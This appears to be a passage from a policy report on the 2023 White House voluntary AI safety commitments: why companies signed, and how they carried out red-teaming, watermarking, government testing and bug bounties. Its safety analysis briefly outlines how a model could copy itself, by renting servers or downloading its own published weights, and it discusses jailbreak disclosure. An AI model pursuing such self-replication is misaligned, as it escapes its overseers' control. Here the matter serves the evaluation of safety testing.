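The sentence about roles was most useful to companies that mainly build products on other developers' models. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, is a clear example. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has trained some of its own models but also relies on other developers' models.

The new scope clause has little effect on Palantir. It compares a new model with the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment", so a company that hasn't produced a model has nothing to compare. If Palantir puts another developer's newest model into its software, the promises about testing and reporting on new models don't clearly apply, because Palantir didn't produce that model. If Salesforce trains an existing model further on customer-service conversations, the result is in some sense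 a new model, but it is unclear from the text whether Salesforce has "produced" it.

Under a stricter reading of the pledge, Palantir would have to test its finished product, whoever made the model inside it, because the heading commits companies to red-teaming "models or systems" and Palantir's software is a system. But the detailed promise below the heading refers to "new models within scope", and Palantir could cite the sentence about roles to argue that the developer tests the model and Palantir is responsible only for what it adds.

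The connections Palantir adds to another developer's model can be the riskiest part of the system. Tool use is one of the five risk areas, but the original developer can test it only in general terms because it doesn't know which databases or machines a customer will connect. The company that makes the connections is in the best position to test them, but the September text doesn't clearly commit it to doing so.

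The pledge on model weights fits these companies even less well, and Wang and colleagues later criticised this mismatch. The only pledges that clearly apply to Palantir are the three that don't depend on particular models, which cover information sharing, societal research and society's major problems.

The White House fact sheet made the commitments sound much stronger than they were. In it, all eight companies commit to internal and external testing of "their AI systems before their release", which would plainly include Palantir's and Salesforce's products. The July fact sheet had overstated the pledges in the same way, but the July signatories all built large models and could expect to release a covered one eventually. A company that never trains its own model could release AI products for years without having to do any of the testing the fact sheet describes.

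### Whether the new wording binds the first seven companies

The September document does not state that it replaces or amends the July one, and it lists no signatories. The fact sheet attributes the new commitments to "these eight leading AI companies" and mentions that the administration had already secured the July pledges from seven others. It does not indicate that the seven signed again. The July pledges were to remain in effect until regulation took their place, and a second set of voluntary pledges is not regulation, which also suggests that the September document did not replace them.

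OpenAI seems to have assumed that the July text still applied to it. In November 2025, OpenAI's page of pledges still had the original wording, including the industry-frontier clause. Its remark about DALL-E 3 also fits the July text better. That text has a threshold for image generators, which DALL-E 3 passed. The September clause might require comparing an image generator with GPT-4, which makes little sense. The remark is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI may have compared one image generator with another without consulting either clause.

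Other sources treat the pledges as a single set. In July 2023, an official told reporters that the White House would welcome other companies "joining these commitments", according to NPR (2023). When Apple signed a year later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) referred to "the voluntary commitments" of fifteen companies as though there were only one text. But this wording is weak evidence of a single text, because the same sentence calls all fifteen companies American, although Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British.

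Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope of the commitments" in September, which sounds as if the change applied to every company. They also cite the September clause as one reason for judging all sixteen companies by their flagship models. Because they took their list of risk areas from the July text, they in effect scored every company against a mixture of the two texts.

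The most natural conclusion is that each group is bound by the text it accepted. As the recipient of the promise, the White House could perhaps have excused the first seven companies from testing for irrelevant risks, but it could not have enlarged their promise without their agreement. The September scope clause would enlarge it for any of them that was behind the frontier. The change would make little difference to OpenAI, which had the industry's best model in 2023. But if Meta released a successor to Llama 2 that still trailed GPT-4, it would owe outside testing and a report under the September text but not under the July one.

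Apple's position is the least clear, because the 2024 fact sheet doesn't identify which text Apple signed. The July wording would commit Apple to testing and reports only for a model that beat the industry frontier. The September wording would commit it to both for every major new model it publicly released that was better than its previous best.

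## Why eight more companies signed, and Apple after them

On 12 September 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and White House chief of staff Jeff Zients met executives from the eight new signatories at the White House. The White House fact sheet did not list the president as a host. According to a Washington Post story, reposted by Blogsia as *Nvidia, Palantir, IBM and more companies join White House AI pledge*, an official expected the conversation to cover much the same ground as the July meeting. The official also said the pledges would apply to the next system each company released, a simpler description than the scope clause the companies had accepted.

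The eight companies had much less in common than the first seven. Only Cohere and Stability AI were mainly model developers. Salesforce and Palantir sold software to other organisations, including, in Palantir's case, armies and intelligence agencies. The other four were in different businesses again:

- Adobe sold Photoshop and other creative software, and had begun adding image generation to it.
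- IBM sold software, consulting and computing services to companies and governments.
- Nvidia designed the chips on which most developers train their models.
- Scale AI labelled training data for developers such as OpenAI, and tested models.

The administration presented this variety as deliberate. A senior official explained in Saenz's CNN report, *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*, that the July companies trained large AI systems, while the new group came from a broader part of the industry, including companies that sell to other businesses or do creative work.

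### The reasons the companies gave

Scale AI's *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), one of the fuller explanations for signing, argues that developers have to understand a model's weaknesses to improve it, so the pledges were "not only the right thing to do, but practical." The post also advertises Scale's business, pointing out that companies can't keep the commitments without thorough testing of their models, a service Scale sold. The company had just built the platform for the public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON. It therefore had a commercial reason to want other companies to sign.

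Adobe's interest was similar. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, told Axios that the company had worked on responsible AI for four years and led the Content Authenticity Initiative, a project for identifying content made or edited with AI. "We need that momentum from the White House," he said. Under the fifth pledge, on marking AI-made images and sound, other companies would do the kind of work Adobe was already promoting. Adobe also used the occasion to urge the other signatories to support the FAIR Act, a bill to protect people's rights to their digital likenesses.

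Akash Jain, the president of Palantir's US government business, attended the meeting. In FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*, he calls good AI governance essential for "open competition and maintaining US leadership" and praises talks that could lead to safeguards "without stopping AI development". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had already told a Senate committee that a pause in AI development could let China get ahead, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir Among First Tech Firms to Promise White House They Won’t Use*. Gizmodo also asked Palantir about its military and government AI contracts but got no answer.

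Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Axios (2023) that governments were acting early this time, before most companies had deployed the technology. He was pleased that officials were consulting experienced researchers. He also wanted regulators to focus on likely harms, such as misinformation, phishing and leaks of private data, instead of "this extreme vision of the future". His view is a little surprising because Cohere had just promised to pay significant attention to self-replicating models, although under the September text, it could skip that subject if it wasn't relevant.

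Nvidia announced its support in a blog post that describes the pledges and the day's events but doesn't explain why the company signed. The post gives more space to Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, who testified to a Senate subcommittee that day. Dally suggested that checking exceptionally large new models was a natural job for regulators, but asked them not to discourage the thousands of smaller developers.

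Salesforce, IBM and Stability AI gave no clear explanation when they signed, and Stability AI's reasons are still unknown. A year later, Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) described all eight signatories as "enterprise" companies, which sell to other organisations, and connected the pledges with earning customers' trust. After the 2024 presidential election, a reporter asked IBM whether it would keep the pledges. Its reply, in FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, supports "robust protections" but opposes mandatory audits by outsiders. A company with that view might well prefer a voluntary promise to test its models, but IBM did not give this as its reason for signing.

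All these statements were publicity. They show how each company wanted customers and politicians to see its signature, but a company may have had other reasons it preferred not to mention.

### Pressure from the White House and a senator

The White House must at least have coordinated the announcement, since eight companies as different as Adobe and Palantir are unlikely to have decided independently to sign on the same Tuesday. It probably approached many of them itself. Officials had said in July that others would be welcome, and the White House said in its September fact sheet that the administration had "secured" the new commitments. But the public accounts do not show who contacted whom, when the talks began or whether any company refused.

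The White House may have wanted a second round of signatures so that it had something to announce while other action on AI was pending. This is an inference from the timing, since no official gave that reason. According to Saenz, the administration had expected to issue its first executive actions on AI that summer, but in September an official still wouldn't give a date. Congress had passed nothing significant either, and *Adobe, others join White House's voluntary commitments on AI* (Bartz, 2023), a Reuters report, described the pledges as a stopgap.

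Mark Warner, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, was also pressing companies to join. On 24 July, three days after the first ceremony, he urged the administration to build on the commitments, according to his office's press release *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). On 16 August he wrote to companies that had not joined. Another release from his office, *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023), lists six of them: Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI.

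In the letters, Warner (2023) told the chief executives that he had hoped their companies would take part. He asked each whether their company was talking to the administration about joining, whether it already did what the pledges required and, if not, whether it was willing to start.

Of the six companies Warner wrote to, Scale AI and Stability AI signed within four weeks, Apple signed after eleven months, and Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral never joined. His letters may have hurried the first two, but they may already have been negotiating, a possibility he allowed for in his opening question. The letters also can't explain most of the September list, because he didn't write to Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir or Salesforce.

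Warner may have had more influence on the wording. In July he had advised the administration to extend the pledges to less capable models, which he thought people could also misuse. The September scope clause extended them to such models for companies behind the frontier. It did not go as far as Warner wanted, since he had asked the July signatories to apply every pledge to their weaker models too. There is no direct evidence that the clause came from him.

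White House recruitment is a good explanation for why the eight companies signed on the same day and why their businesses were so varied. It doesn't explain why they agreed, since the administration could not have forced them to.

### Influence over the coming rules

A company that hoped to influence new rules had good reason to sign in September. Biden's executive order was still in draft, and he would not sign it until 30 October. On 13 September, the day after the White House event, Senator Schumer hosted AI executives at a closed Senate forum on legislation. Companies presumably wanted to arrive having recently promised to act responsibly.

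At least three of the eight had a direct connection to the forum. The Washington Post reported that IBM and Palantir were due to attend both meetings, and Saenz lists Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the expected guests. Adobe's Rao wrote that talks between government and industry would help ensure that AI laws supported innovation as well as protecting the public, which comes close to saying openly that Adobe wanted to help shape those laws.

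Senator Amy Klobuchar mentioned the new pledges at a hearing the same day and asked Dally what Nvidia was doing to ensure responsible use of AI, according to a hearing summary by the Tiber Creek Group (2023). He described guidance that Nvidia applied to its internal models, as well as NeMo Guardrails, software it had released in April to keep language models from producing offensive or inaccurate text. By prompting the question, the pledge gave Nvidia a chance to present itself well.

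Cohere made the most explicit use of its signature. In October it sent a written submission, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), to one of Schumer's later forums. On the first page, Cohere describes itself as the only developer of language models to have signed both the White House's "Updated Voluntary Commitments" and a similar Canadian code. In the rest of the submission, Cohere asks for policies that would help newer AI companies compete with large technology firms, and calls fear of human extinction a distraction, perhaps a convenient one for established companies.

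The White House never announced that it had changed the text, but Cohere evidently knew, given the word "updated". The new sentence about companies having different responsibilities also suited Cohere, which wanted separate treatment for enterprise AI, but it is unclear whether Cohere or any other company asked for the sentence.

The weakness of this explanation is that a company didn't have to sign to be heard. Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that year, was on the guest list for Schumer's forum. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, lists a statement by its chief executive, Clement Delangue, for the same event. Neither company was on the White House list. There is also no sign that signing got Stability AI any particular opportunity in Washington. Wanting influence may still have made signing attractive to IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Adobe and Cohere.

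### Business customers and federal contracts

Most of the September signatories sold to organisations, many of which were nervous about generative AI. Tech Monitor cited a new study in which business leaders were delaying AI projects because they lacked guidance and clear regulation. CIO Dive cited a McKinsey report in which more than half of leaders named inaccuracy and cybersecurity as risks. Suppliers could hope that a promise made at the White House would reassure these leaders.

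This fits Salesforce, IBM and Cohere best. The website Plushcap's summary of Cohere's announcement describes the company as joining other enterprise AI leaders and highlights data protection. In his interview, Gomez said that organisations need certain protections before they adopt AI, and that the White House team cared about providing them.

But the pledges gave those customers little of what he said they needed. At most, signing could make a supplier look generally responsible. Gomez said the customers' big concern was that a model might absorb a company's confidential data and leak it to outsiders. None of the eight pledges promises to prevent this, although the seventh supports research on privacy. He also said that guidelines would make Cohere and its customers more comfortable about going ahead, but he was talking about future regulation for particular uses, such as medicine and law.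 The pledges contain no such guidelines.

Stability AI fits this explanation less well than the others, because its best-known product was an image generator that anyone could download. Databricks also counts against the explanation. It sold data and AI software to businesses but didn't sign, even though a senator had personally asked it to join.

The federal government was a very large customer, and it was about to change how it bought AI. The White House announced in its September fact sheet that its budget office would soon publish draft guidance on how agencies should develop, buy and use AI systems. *These tech giants are at the White House today to talk about*, an NPR report (Ordoñez, 2023), mentioned the same plans. If companies signed partly to win federal business, we would expect current and aspiring government suppliers to be prominent on the list.

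The list partly fits that description. Palantir worked for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and sent the head of its government business to the meeting. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, went to the White House in October for the executive order. He said in *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the government's "massive purchasing power can set the bar" for trustworthy AI. In its Senate submission, Cohere asked lawmakers to encourage agencies to buy from a variety of AI companies, especially emerging ones, rather than from established technology firms, and proposed pilot programmes to get agencies started.

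All of this shows that the companies cared about federal purchasing, but not that they expected signing to help them win contracts. The fact sheet offers signatories no preference, and there is no known case of an agency counting the pledges in a company's favour when it awarded a contract. Palantir had won its government work long before it signed.

Signing may also have helped Scale AI get government work. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up to test advanced models, later chose Scale as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. But the government had also picked Scale for the DEF CON exercise before the company signed the pledges, so its testing skills may explain both choices. Nvidia's post *National Institute of Standards and Technology Launches Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* mentions the pledges as part of the company's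 record of working with governments, but Nvidia was joining an advisory group, not making a sale.

### A cheap promise

Signing placed little burden on the companies. The Deccan Herald noted that the measures were not regulations and that the government did not enforce them. The September text also let companies skip irrelevant tests and take their contracts into account. Many companies were probably doing some of the work already. Prem Trivedi of the Open Technology Institute, who had wanted firmer pledges in 2023, told FedScoop in 2024 that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing".

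Palantir is the best example of a company with little to lose by signing, since the pledges on testing and reporting didn't clearly apply to products built on other developers' models. It could appear beside OpenAI and Google on a list of responsible companies and change almost nothing about how it operated.

However, the softer wording is a poor explanation for why Cohere and Stability AI signed. The September scope clause committed Cohere to outside testing of models that the July clause would have left out. If Cohere had wanted to sign with as few obligations as possible, the July wording would have suited it better.

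The fact that the pledges required little can't explain the timing either, or why some companies stayed away. If signing had no drawbacks and brought some good publicity, nearly every AI company should have wanted to do it. Either the White House didn't ask everyone, or some companies thought a public promise might lead to awkward questions later or extra work for a small staff. But because the pledges required so little, a company with only a faint hope of pleasing customers or officials could probably still decide that signing was worthwhile.

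### The fear of being left out, and the companies that stayed out

By August 2023, a company could also attract unwelcome attention by not signing, because Warner's public letters identified companies that had not signed. Cohere regarded OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as its competitors, and all four had signed in July. Adobe and Stability AI competed with OpenAI in image generation. Scale AI wrote that it was grateful to "join fellow industry leaders", which suggests that it valued being associated with the other signatories.

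If this motive had been decisive for the whole group, we would expect companies to sign mainly when their rivals had. But Nvidia signed even though its main competitors in AI chips, AMD and Intel, were not on the July list and never joined. Palantir and Scale AI didn't have obvious direct rivals among the first seven either. And Midjourney, a well-known maker of image generators, didn't join even after Stability AI and Adobe had signed.

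xAI is the most conspicuous absence. FedScoop contacted all sixteen signatories in late 2024 and noted that no public announcement had named xAI as a signatory. It could not establish whether the White House had asked the company to sign or whether its leaders had declined. Musk was willing to discuss AI rules in Washington, since he was due at Schumer's forum the day after the September signing.

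Timing may partly explain why xAI and Mistral were missing. Neither had released a model by 12 September 2023, so the White House may not have thought of them as leading developers. But both had released several by the time Apple signed, and they were still missing. The administration had accepted a Canadian company and a British one, so being French doesn't explain Mistral's absence.

Warner asked Databricks, Midjourney and Mistral about joining. It is unclear whether the White House asked them or Hugging Face, and none of the four seems to have given a public reason for staying out. The pledge to protect model weights covers only unreleased weights, and Meta and Stability AI both signed although they gave models away, so that pledge would not necessarily have put off Hugging Face, a company devoted to sharing models. Without knowing whether the four companies were invited, we can't treat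 their absence as evidence that the pledges were too demanding, or too weak to be worth signing.

### Apple signs in July 2024

Apple joined on 26 July 2024, a year after the first seven companies. The White House announced this in a progress report on Biden's executive order and said the signature was "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Apple doesn't appear to have published its own explanation.

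Most reporters connected Apple's decision with Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers that it had presented in June. Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* notes that Apple had also arranged to build OpenAI's ChatGPT into its products. Tom's Guide's *Apple signs AI safety pact alongside OpenAI and Meta* points out that the first test version of the iPhone software with Apple Intelligence came out within days of the White House announcement. Ordinary users would have to wait until October, according to *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (Crouse, 2024).

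Apple may have waited so long to sign because in September 2023 it had no major generative AI product for customers to worry about. By the following summer it was about to put one on a very large number of phones, and Axios (2024) observed that combining the iPhone with AI would give Apple a greater responsibility for people's privacy. Promising to test its systems could help Apple meet that responsibility and reassure consumers, rather than the business customers who mattered to Salesforce or Cohere.

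But the White House's schedule could explain the exact date just as well. The announcement came 270 days after Biden signed the executive order (Tech Brew, 2024). Federal agencies had finished the tasks due by then, and the administration was publicising their work. It seems likely that Apple agreed at some point that summer and that officials saved the news for their progress report. If so, the announcement could have come close to the test release partly by coincidence.

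Some of the other explanations don't fit Apple well. Apple could not have signed to shape an executive order that was already nine months old, although it might still have hoped to influence Congress. It sold mostly to consumers, so federal contracts were not central to its business. Signing was no less of a burden than it had been the previous September, so the light burden doesn't explain why Apple changed its position, if it had ever taken one.

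Not wanting to be left out is a more plausible motive for Apple than for most of the September group. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed at the start, so Apple was the only one of the five largest American technology companies that had not. Warner wrote to its chief executive, Tim Cook, that he was disappointed not to see Apple on the list, but the company did not sign until eleven months after his letter. Apple may have cared about being absent only once it had an AI product to sell, or the White House may have approached it again in 2024. Neither Apple nor the administration has given a public account that settles the question.

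## What companies did in the first eighteen months, and the first outside judgments

By the end of 2024 the signatories had formed an industry association, let the public and two governments test some of their models, and made further safety promises at a summit in Seoul. It is hard to tell how much of this the White House pledges caused, because some of the work had begun before July 2023 and companies that never signed took part in some of the rest.

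The companies are the main source for what they did. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories to describe their progress. Amazon (Schrantz, 2025), Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI replied about the White House pledges. Microsoft replied only about a separate accord on elections.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the DEF CON test

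By the end of July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the kind the second pledge called for. Amazon joined later. In October 2023, the Forum named an executive director and published its first paper on red-teaming.

The four founders and several philanthropic donors also created a $10 million AI Safety Fund to pay outside researchers to develop new ways of testing models. OpenAI told the Brennan Center that by November 2024 the fund had paid just over $3 million to twelve grantees in four countries. OpenAI also described a working group, formed after the companies signed, that was designing a confidential channel for developers to warn each other if they found that one of their models could help make a weapon or copy itself.

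The Forum does what the pledges ask for, but they may not have produced it. Four competitors are unlikely to have agreed on a new association in the ten days between the ceremony and the end of the month. They had probably planned it while negotiating with the White House, and the pledge may even have been written with the Forum in mind. The working group is more likely to have come from the pledges, because OpenAI says it began after the signing and connects it with the commitments. Outsiders can read the Forum's papers but can't see whether any company has ever sent a warning.

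In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention tried to make chatbots misbehave in a public red-teaming event. The pledges did not prompt the event, which the White House had announced in May, eleven weeks before the ceremony. If either influenced the other, the planned event probably influenced the first pledge.

DEF CON also tested something different from what the companies had promised. The pledge was about specialists probing a new model for serious dangers, whereas a crowd is better at finding everyday faults. A smaller exercise the following January used questions that a virologist hired to look for weapons risks would probably never have asked. Foreign Policy's *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) describes how journalists, experts and state election officials asked several models about the coming presidential election and found accuracy problems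 similar to those at DEF CON.

### Government testers

The 2023 pledges gave governments no part in testing. That changed after Biden's executive order of October 2023, when the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute. Many of the signatories joined the institute's consortium, an advisory group that also included universities and other organisations, but membership didn't oblige a company to hand over a model.

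On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute took a more important step by announcing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing. OpenAI then gave the American institute and its British counterpart early access to a research version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI has since described working with both institutes on its safeguards against biological misuse and on security flaws in finished products.

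Britain had moved first. Its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, began building a testing team in November 2023, published results for four large language models and ran several tests before release. Anthropic told the news service MLex that British experts had tested its latest Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before launch and shared the results with their American colleagues, as reported by Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*

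Government testers are well suited to the independent expert testing the companies promised, because the developer doesn't hire them and they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. The pledges may have made it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to reach testing agreements with the American institute, since both had already accepted outside testing in principle. But the other five July signatories had accepted it too, and none of them had such an agreement in 2024.

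Google and Microsoft had signed the 2023 pledges but did not agree to government testing of their models until May 2026, on the same day as xAI, which had never signed (SecureWorld, *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, 2026). By then the institute had a new name and had completed more than forty assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic had also renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

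### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. Nine of the fifteen companies that had made White House pledges in 2023 were among them: the seven July signatories, Cohere and IBM.

The White House pledges never set a level of risk that would stop a release, which was one of their largest gaps. In the Seoul text, companies addressed this gap by promising to publish policies explaining how they would assess severe risks and at what thresholds they would have to act. Each company still chose its own thresholds, but outsiders could compare its published policy with what it did.

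The White House pledges look like one of several influences on the Seoul commitments, and perhaps not the main one. Shannon Kellogg, Amazon's vice-president of public policy, was quoted in Transformer as saying that the pledges had "served as a foundation" for work with governments around the world. That is plausible for the nine companies that signed both texts, because they had already promised at the White House to test for many of the same dangers. But Google, in its account to the Brennan Center, presented the Seoul promises as a continuation of the British summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI had published its own policy of the kind promised in Seoul, the Preparedness Framework, five months earlier. xAI and Mistral signed in Seoul without having signed at the White House.

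### The first reviews, in July 2024

The first anniversary brought two outside reviews. They used different methods and reached somewhat different conclusions.

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, asked the seven July signatories what they had done and received six replies. She found better red-teaming and watermarking but little transparency. FedScoop's summary of her findings also lists progress on security and research into societal risks, with more to do on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems. Asking companies directly can bring out unpublished work, but it also lets them choose which work to mention.

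The AI policy newsletter Transformer relied on Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses developers' safety work. He judged that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often implementing them weakly. When he reviewed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, he found one problem with bug bounties and another with self-replication tests.

Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledges name self-replication as one of five risk areas. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company ran no specific test for this, but said it did assess its models for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

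Meta's answer has some merit. A model needs hacking skills to break into a computer and copy itself there, so one that fails a hacking test is less likely to manage it. But a model could also avoid breaking in by renting a server with stolen or earned money. Meta publishes the weights of many of its models, and those models could download their own weights instead of stealing them. A hacking test would not measure a model's ability to copy itself this way.

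It is unclear whether Meta or Microsoft broke the pledge. Meta could argue that the July text didn't cover its models because they had never passed the industry frontier, and Microsoft could point out that its main products ran on OpenAI's models. Meta made neither argument in its reply and instead defended the testing itself.

Stein-Perlman had already questioned how much outside testing was going on. His May 2024 AI Lab Watch post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* said that METR, the best-known independent tester of models for dangerous abilities, seemed to have had no special access to new models in the ten months since the companies signed. The nonprofit had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, before the signing, and many people in AI safety assumed that it routinely saw new models before release.

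This doesn't prove a breach, because a company could use other experts. OpenAI reported that more than seventy outsiders had helped assess GPT-4o, and that it had worked with two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, on GPT-4o and o1. A large group of specialists can cover many subjects, but an organisation like METR can run the same demanding tests on successive models and compare the results.

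### One week for GPT-4o

The most detailed evidence about how a company carried out its testing came from a leak. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That summer the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on the safety team, and one said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

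A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the paper a more favourable account. The team had anticipated the problem and agreed with senior managers in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff did dry runs for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the company's internal safety advisers to expect little time to study the results.

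The team member insisted that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had tested extensively, both internally and externally, to comply with the White House commitments, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

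The two accounts agree on most of the facts but differ on whether a week of testing, with a fallback ready, amounts to taking the promise seriously. Nobody quoted in the story claimed that the model was dangerous, and many employees had expected it to pass. But they were dismayed that the company had treated its new procedure as an afterthought. If OpenAI would fit the tests around a launch date for a model that seemed safe, it might do the same for one that seemed unsafe.

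None of this clearly breaks the red-teaming pledge, which sets no minimum testing period. A one-week test can still be internal, external, specialised and detailed. OpenAI probably did comply, as it said, though its critics were probably also right that the process had gone badly.

The reporting pledge has a similar gap: it sets no deadline, so a late report still counts. OpenAI dates its report on GPT-4o to August 2024, about three months after people began using the model. These reports are meant to tell users about a model's limits, but millions of people may rely on a model before its report appears. According to Miller, White House adviser Ben Buchanan praised the companies in September for having "lived up to" their promise to publish a report with each major new system, which was generous in the case of GPT-4o.

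David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, offered one explanation for this kind of haste. In written testimony to a Senate committee, Harris (2024) recalled that Facebook had tried in 2018 to show users fewer viral videos. TikTok took over that audience, and Facebook and Instagram later filled their feeds with the same kind of video to win it back. He called the White House pledges "positive steps" but not enough, because a company that restrains itself leaves room for a less careful rival. The pledges should have reduced this problem because they covered most of the leading developers at once, but their standards were so loose that a company could still gain time by testing less than its competitors.

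### Bug bounties and the fear of a ban

Reviewers found some of the weakest performance on the fourth pledge, to encourage outsiders to report problems. Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI's bounty scheme excluded problems with the models themselves. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded from their own bounty schemes cases in which a model helped with misuse, as well as jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model drops its safeguards.

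The White House text lets a company add AI systems to a bounty programme it already has, and most existing programmes pay for ordinary software flaws. A company that does this might reward someone who finds a way to read other customers' chats but pay nothing to someone who gets the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The second discovery is much closer to what the red-teaming pledge is about.

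OpenAI's scheme paid between $200 and $20,000 per discovery but excluded problems with its models. Stein-Perlman counted that exclusion as a failure to keep the commitment, but OpenAI could probably claim to have complied in the same way as the other three. Google had also supported the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, a contest to find prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. The pledge allows contests too, though this one covered only image generators.

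Companies' terms of service were a more basic problem for outside researchers than the lack of a reward. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, someone has to ask it to, and the terms generally forbid such requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the rules companies use against misuse also discourage good-faith safety testing. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to punish such work.

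That June, three of the paper's contributors wrote more bluntly in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that few signatories had kept their pledge to encourage outsiders to find and report problems (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). Researchers who broke a company's terms of service risked losing their accounts or being sued. Klyman and colleagues were campaigning for a new law, so they had reason to stress the failures. They acknowledged that some companies supported the idea, but several had told them they would not change their policies until the government required it.

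They answered the objection that academics already publish plenty of AI safety research by saying that much of it comes from groups directly connected to the companies they study. The risk of a ban is more likely to deter researchers without such connections. This matters for the pledge because the company ends up choosing its critics, even if unintentionally.

According to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, OpenAI and Anthropic now run bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear outputs. They are also the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Most of the July signatories have therefore not improved on this point since Stein-Perlman assessed them.

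### What the companies reported about themselves

Google and OpenAI published progress updates in the autumn of 2023, and Salesforce did so a year later. In November 2024 six of the July signatories sent MLex detailed accounts of their work, while Inflection sent a short statement. When the Brennan Center wrote to companies that December, it listed the material it had already found, which included nothing on the White House pledges for Inflection, Palantir or Stability AI.

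The January replies varied a great deal, even on two of the most concrete promises.

| Company | Testing by outsiders | Marking AI-made images, video and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Worked with other companies on test methods for weapons risks and deception by models | Invisible watermarks in images and video from its Nova models |
| Google | Named no outside tester of its frontier models | SynthID watermarks, extended from images and sound to video and text |
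| Inflection | "Exploring ways" to involve independent experts | No formal system yet |
| OpenAI | More than seventy experts for GPT-4o, as well as METR and Apollo Research | Origin data in DALL-E 3 images and Sora videos, and a watermark in its voice model |
| Palantir | Offered customers testing tools, since it doesn't focus on building foundation models | Tracks where data comes from, and was exploring ways to detect AI content |
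| Stability AI | Regularly used "external vendors" | Origin data in images and video made through its online service |

The strongest evidence of progress in the replies concerns watermarking, the pledge that had required the most new work from most companies. Google went beyond its promise by also marking text, which the pledge didn't cover. But the effect depends on how people use a model. Stability AI described adding origin data to content made through its own service, which people don't use if they download one of its image generators and run it at home. OpenAI acknowledged that people can remove origin data, though they can't easily fake it.

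Inflection was unusually candid in saying that it had no watermarking system, only planned to publish regular reports on its models, and was still looking into testing by independent experts. Two months earlier its chief executive, Sean White, had told MLex that the company was continuing to work on "internal and external red-teaming". The two statements can just about be reconciled if White meant that the company was preparing to do external red-teaming.

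Inflection had also copied its list of commitments from the White House fact sheet, in which companies commit to testing all their AI systems before release, rather than from the narrower full text. It was therefore admitting that it had fallen short of the fact sheet's standard, though it may have had no such obligation under the full text if none of its models had surpassed the industry frontier.

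Palantir, by contrast, argued that most of the pledges didn't really apply to it. It said it had acted in their spirit by helping customers use other developers' models responsibly. It attached a guide to testing products built on such models, which uses the example of software that summarizes a hospital patient's records for the next nurse on duty. The outgoing nurse checks each summary before saving it, and Palantir sorts any mistakes by type, such as missing information or a suspected illness stated as fact. This work is useful, but it also shows that a signatory could report progress on the first pledge while doing something far from its wording.

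Stability AI set up its internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after signing. It may have tested its models less formally before then, but the date suggests that it added something new after signing. This is better evidence that the pledges had an effect than most of the larger companies' examples, although Stability AI didn't claim that the pledges were the reason.

### The limits of self-reports

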